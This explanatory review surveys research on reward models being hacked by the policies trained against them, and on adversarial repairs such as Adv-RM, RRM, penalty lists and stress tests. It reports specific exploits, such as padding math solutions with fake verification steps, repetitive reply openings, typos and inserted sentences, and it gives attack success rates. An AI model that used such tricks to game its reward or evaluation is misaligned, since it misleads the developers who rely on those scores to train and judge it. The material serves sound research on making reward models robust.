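The overall score on RewardBench, the benchmark of ordinary responses, rose from 83.29 to 83.99. Accuracy rose from 61.18 to 64.04 on difficult chat comparisons and from 89.38 to 90.70 on reasoning, but fell from 97.21 to 96.09 on easier chat comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so the benchmark was not an independent test. The overall change is too small to explain the longer training runs, but it suggests that the repair did little harm to the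 reward model's judgements of ordinary responses.

### Random answers as a cheaper alternative

Bukharin and colleagues also compared Adv-RM with *RRM* (2024), a method that needs no attacker. RRM addresses features that raise a response's score whatever the prompt, such as neat formatting. If people's preferred answers contain more lists than the rejected ones, a reward model can learn to score lists highly whether or not they answer the question. RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt. For a question about tax, the preferred response might be a plain answer and the rejected one a well-formatted recipe, so formatting becomes a less reliable guide to which response is preferred.

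Bukharin and colleagues used answers to other prompts as attacks, and none succeeded. Reward models therefore already reject irrelevant answers, so RRM's benefit can't come from teaching them to do so. It probably comes from weakening the link between reward and features such as lists, which also appear in relevant answers.

RRM was a strong baseline in the experiments with human preferences, but training with Adv-RM was still much more stable. Developers could use both methods, since they add different kinds of pairs, but Bukharin and colleagues report no experiment that combines them.

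Pathmanathan and Huang's results also favour examples made to fool a particular reward model. They altered the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, because earlier work had found that such pairs were especially influential. Altering both responses in each of these pairs enlarged one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM enlarged it to 340,296. The smaller dataset still produced the more robust reward model on average. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their model is robust in general, since no search of this kind can generate every failure.

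### Why more than 1,000 pairs hurt

In the synthetic experiment, the final policy was best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits because the attacker's responses are repetitive. A thousand answers without punctuation are enough to train the model to lower the score for missing punctuation. Another few thousand add little information but make up a larger share of the training data, which reduces the influence of the human or gold preferences.

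Another possible cause, which Bukharin and colleagues do not discuss, is the way the pairs are built. Every preferred response comes from the starting policy and every rejected one from the attacker, so a reward model could fit the pairs by giving higher scores to text that resembles the starting policy's, whatever its quality. This would act like a KL penalty, delaying hacking but also holding back real improvement, and the effect would grow with the number of pairs. That would be consistent with both the small gain in peak performance and the decline beyond 1,000 pairs. Adding pairs in which the preferred response comes from a better model would help to test this explanation.

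### The cost of two rounds

Bukharin and colleagues put the cost of ordinary RLHF at 224 hours on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, and that of Adv-RM with two rounds at 672. Their running times give this breakdown:

| Step | Ordinary RLHF | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model (4 hours on 8 GPUs) | 32 | 32 |
| Two attackers (12 hours on 16 GPUs each) | – | 384 |
| Two retrained reward models | – | 64 |
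| Final policy (12 hours on 16 GPUs) | 192 | 192 |
| Total A100-hours | 224 | 672 |

The attackers account for most of the extra compute. The total also seems to leave out a third attacker, which has to be trained to find out that the attack fails after two rounds. Including it would bring the total to 864 hours. Training R2 would add another 32 hours if no suitable reward model were available, and trying several values of λ would multiply the compute needed for the attackers.

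RRM takes less compute because it adds only reward-model training. If training time grows in proportion to the data, a dataset five times as large would increase reward-model training from 32 hours to 160 and the total to about 350.

Developers may also be able to use adversarial examples without retraining. *HARVE* (2026) describes a method that edits only a reward model's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score. The method compares the internal states for good and hacked responses, finds the directions in which they differ, and makes the score less sensitive to those directions. On a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hacking, it worked better than fine-tuning across eight reward models. It needs only a small set of examples, which an adversarial policy like Adv-RM's could supply.

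### Does training against one attack protect against another?

Bukharin and colleagues tested their repaired models with the same kind of attack that had produced the training pairs but, as Tamber and colleagues point out, not with standard attacks that edit an existing text. Tamber and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama to measure how well protection carries over from one attack to another.

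Their training methods need no second reward model. For each response in a batch, a program makes a slightly altered copy, and training adds a penalty to the loss if the copy scores higher than the original:

w · max(0, R(altered) − R(original))²

The weight w sets the strength of the training. The alteration might be a typo, a word swap chosen with the model's gradients, or an unrelated sentence added to the text. These changes should rarely improve a response, so no one has to judge the copies. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the numerical vectors that represent the words in the direction that most increases the loss.

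The first three attacks in the table below edit a bad response until it outscores a good one. For these, the number in brackets is the average number of search steps, counting failures as 512. An inserted sentence counts as a success if it raises a good response's score at all.

| Training against | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
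| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| All four combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

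Training against one attack partly protects against others, and works best when the attacks are similar. Training against gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of typing-error attacks by about 20 points but barely affected attacks that insert sentences. Training against inserted sentences almost stopped that attack from working and made the others somewhat harder. Plausible word swaps, which none of the methods trained against directly, still succeeded at least 96% of the time, although they needed more steps.

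The combined method gave the best protection overall. Its average accuracy on two benchmarks of ordinary preferences was 62.9%, compared with 63.3% without adversarial training. Training took about 9 hours on four H100 GPUs and did not require training an attacker policy.

Using a larger reward model did not provide the same protection. When Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models with typing errors, they succeeded 57.3% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter model and 84.0% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model.

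None of these experiments used Adv-RM's examples, so they don't show how a reward model repaired with Adv-RM would perform on edited text. But if training against one kind of edit gives little protection against another, training on a thousand responses that rely on a few tricks probably gives little protection against unrelated ones.

#### Effects on RLHF

Tamber and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with and without the combined adversarial training. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders.

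The policy from the adversarially trained reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% with a coefficient of 0.02. These differences are statistically significant but small. Ordinary RLHF had a much larger effect. At the lower coefficient, the policy from the standard reward model beat the untrained Llama by 55.5% to 39.2%.

Policies trained with the adversarially trained reward models also drifted less from the starting policy, which is consistent with less reward hacking. A more strongly trained version of the reward model had a slightly worse loss on ordinary preferences than the standard one, but it produced policies about as good as the moderate version's. As in the Adv-RM experiments, accuracy on ordinary preferences was a poor predictor of how robust the reward model would be when used to train a policy.

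### Do new errors replace the old ones?

A more direct test of the repair is to collect what a policy exploited, retrain the reward model on it, and train the policy again. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a model that writes mental-health counselling replies and a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

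During an earlier training run, a language model read samples of the policy's replies and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. When the policy trained on the reward model alone, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%.

For the preferred reply in each new pair, Baldo and colleagues chose one that had none of these habits and scored above the 75th percentile. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and had at least one of the habits. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to roughly 30,000 original ones.

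The retrained reward model was about as accurate on ordinary preferences as before (78.61%, compared with 78.48%). But as a policy trained against it, the quality of the counselling again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy learned mostly different habits this time.

This result counts less against Adv-RM than it may seem to, because Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, on replies from an ordinary policy instead of an attacker. Many of the habits were also harmless in a single reply. Opening with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it, which a reward model can't detect by scoring one reply at a time. Still, the policy found other ways to raise its score even though Baldo and colleagues had 15 times as many new pairs as Adv-RM uses per round.

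They recommend leaving the reward model unchanged and adding penalties during policy training. Every five steps, a language model looks for new habits in the policy's replies, and another model checks each reply for those on the current list. With the original reward model, this raised the policy's final score on a counselling benchmark from 3.37 to 3.80. The method can penalize a habit only after it has appeared, but it doesn't require restarting training.

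Repeated repairs do help in other settings, such as rubrics. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) adds new criteria to a rubric whenever an attacker finds a bad answer that outscores an honest one. After the first repair, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, and a second round added criteria against it. The honest answer outscored the exploit on 0.1% of tasks before repair and on 33% afterwards, so the exploit still tied or won on two thirds of them.

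*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of reward-model and policy training, using a gold model for evaluation. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds but was never eliminated, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Adv-RM's gains levelled off after two.

### What does a failed attack prove?

An attack can stop working because the reward model has improved, or because the search is too weak to find the remaining errors. Tamber and colleagues give an example with a model that ranks documents for a search engine. With a small search, attacks using typing errors succeeded 72% of the time before adversarial training and 9% afterwards, so the training seemed to have removed most of the weakness. When the search tried more edits, the rates were 99.7% and 78%.

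Adv-RM has an additional problem because its training pairs depend on R2's scores. Retraining moves R1's scores closer to R2's on the responses the attacker finds, so the attacker has fewer large gaps to exploit, whether or not R2's scores are right. A failed attack therefore shows only that this attacker, with this R2 and this amount of training, could no longer find responses that R1 scores above average and R2 scores very low. The longer RLHF runs are better evidence of a repair because they don't use R2.

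#### Coverage and the worst remaining error

A broader search would seem to offer more assurance, and Shihab and Afrin (2026) examined how much in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They divide possible attacks into cells by the type and size of the edit, and a search algorithm called MAP-Elites keeps the strongest attack it finds in each cell. A cell's severity is the largest rise in score that any attack in it can achieve while making a correct solution wrong.

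Suppose that after retraining, a share ρ of the cells have severity of at most ε. Let S be the highest severity in the remaining cells, including any harm that the retraining did there. Then

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)S

worst severity ≤ max(ε, S)

As ρ approaches 1, the bound on the average approaches ε, but the bound on the worst case doesn't contain ρ. Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based on ρ alone could guarantee a lower worst case. In their proof, every cell starts with the same severity. Even if retraining reduces the severity to zero in all but one cell, the worst case doesn't change.

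They illustrated this with an artificial landscape of 576 cells. They knew the severity of each cell and scaled the severities so that the highest was 1. Whenever the search visited a cell, they set its severity to 0.0167 to simulate a successful repair.

| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.954 |
| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 100% | 0.017 |

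Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. At 96% coverage, the formula limits the average severity to about 0.04, but the worst cell's severity is 15 times that. Training a policy makes this worse, because the highest reward may well be in the cell the search missed.

To guarantee a bound on the worst case, every possible attack must also lie within some distance r of a tested attack, and severity must change by no more than L per unit of distance. If every tested attack then has a severity of at most ε, every possible attack has a severity of at most ε + Lr.

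Shihab and Afrin applied this formula to a real process reward model, using 25 cells and estimates of 0.02 for ε and 0.46 for L. Testing the 20 most severe cells still left r at 1 and the bound at 0.48. r fell to 0, and the bound to 0.02, only when they tested all 25. They stress that neither bound is a guarantee, because L could be higher than anything they observed and 25 cells do not cover all the text a model could write. The same objections would apply to Adv-RM, because nobody knows how far its attacker's responses are from the worst response a policy could write, or how sharply a reward model's score can change between them.

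#### Repairing a process reward model

Shihab and Afrin then attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that Tiwari and colleagues' policy had fooled with a single empty sentence. In this attack, a solution's score was usually the average of its step scores instead of the lowest. Their search took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, made the final answer wrong, and added text. The successful attacks added steps that appeared to check the work.

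Padding of this kind can raise an average through simple arithmetic. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, adding m steps with an average score of ū changes the overall average by

m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄)

For instance, adding four steps that score 1.0 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.8. It can't raise the lowest score, because the original lowest-scoring step is still there. On 107 problems, the search found 44 successful attacks when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, and only one when it was the lowest.

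For the repair, they collected 20 successful attacks on 53 of the problems. They then fine-tuned the model to score each attacked solution below the original, and added a loss term to keep its scores for clean solutions stable. A new search on the other 54 problems found successful attacks on 8 before the repair and on 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the random seed. The largest rise in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its size before the repair.

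The repaired model also became better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores became less accurate estimates of whether a solution was correct. Fine-tuning on clean solutions alone changed nothing, so the attacks caused the improvement. Attacks found by random search worked at least as well as those from MAP-Elites, even though the random set had only 13 pairs. Keeping a varied collection of attacks therefore did not measurably improve the repair.

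That comparison couldn't show much about variety, because every successful attack used to repair the model was a form of the same padding trick. For the same reason, the experiment shows that a repair can carry over to new problems, but it doesn't show whether the repair would work against other tricks. No edit removed the whole solution, so the results also leave open whether the repaired model would still reward an empty answer.
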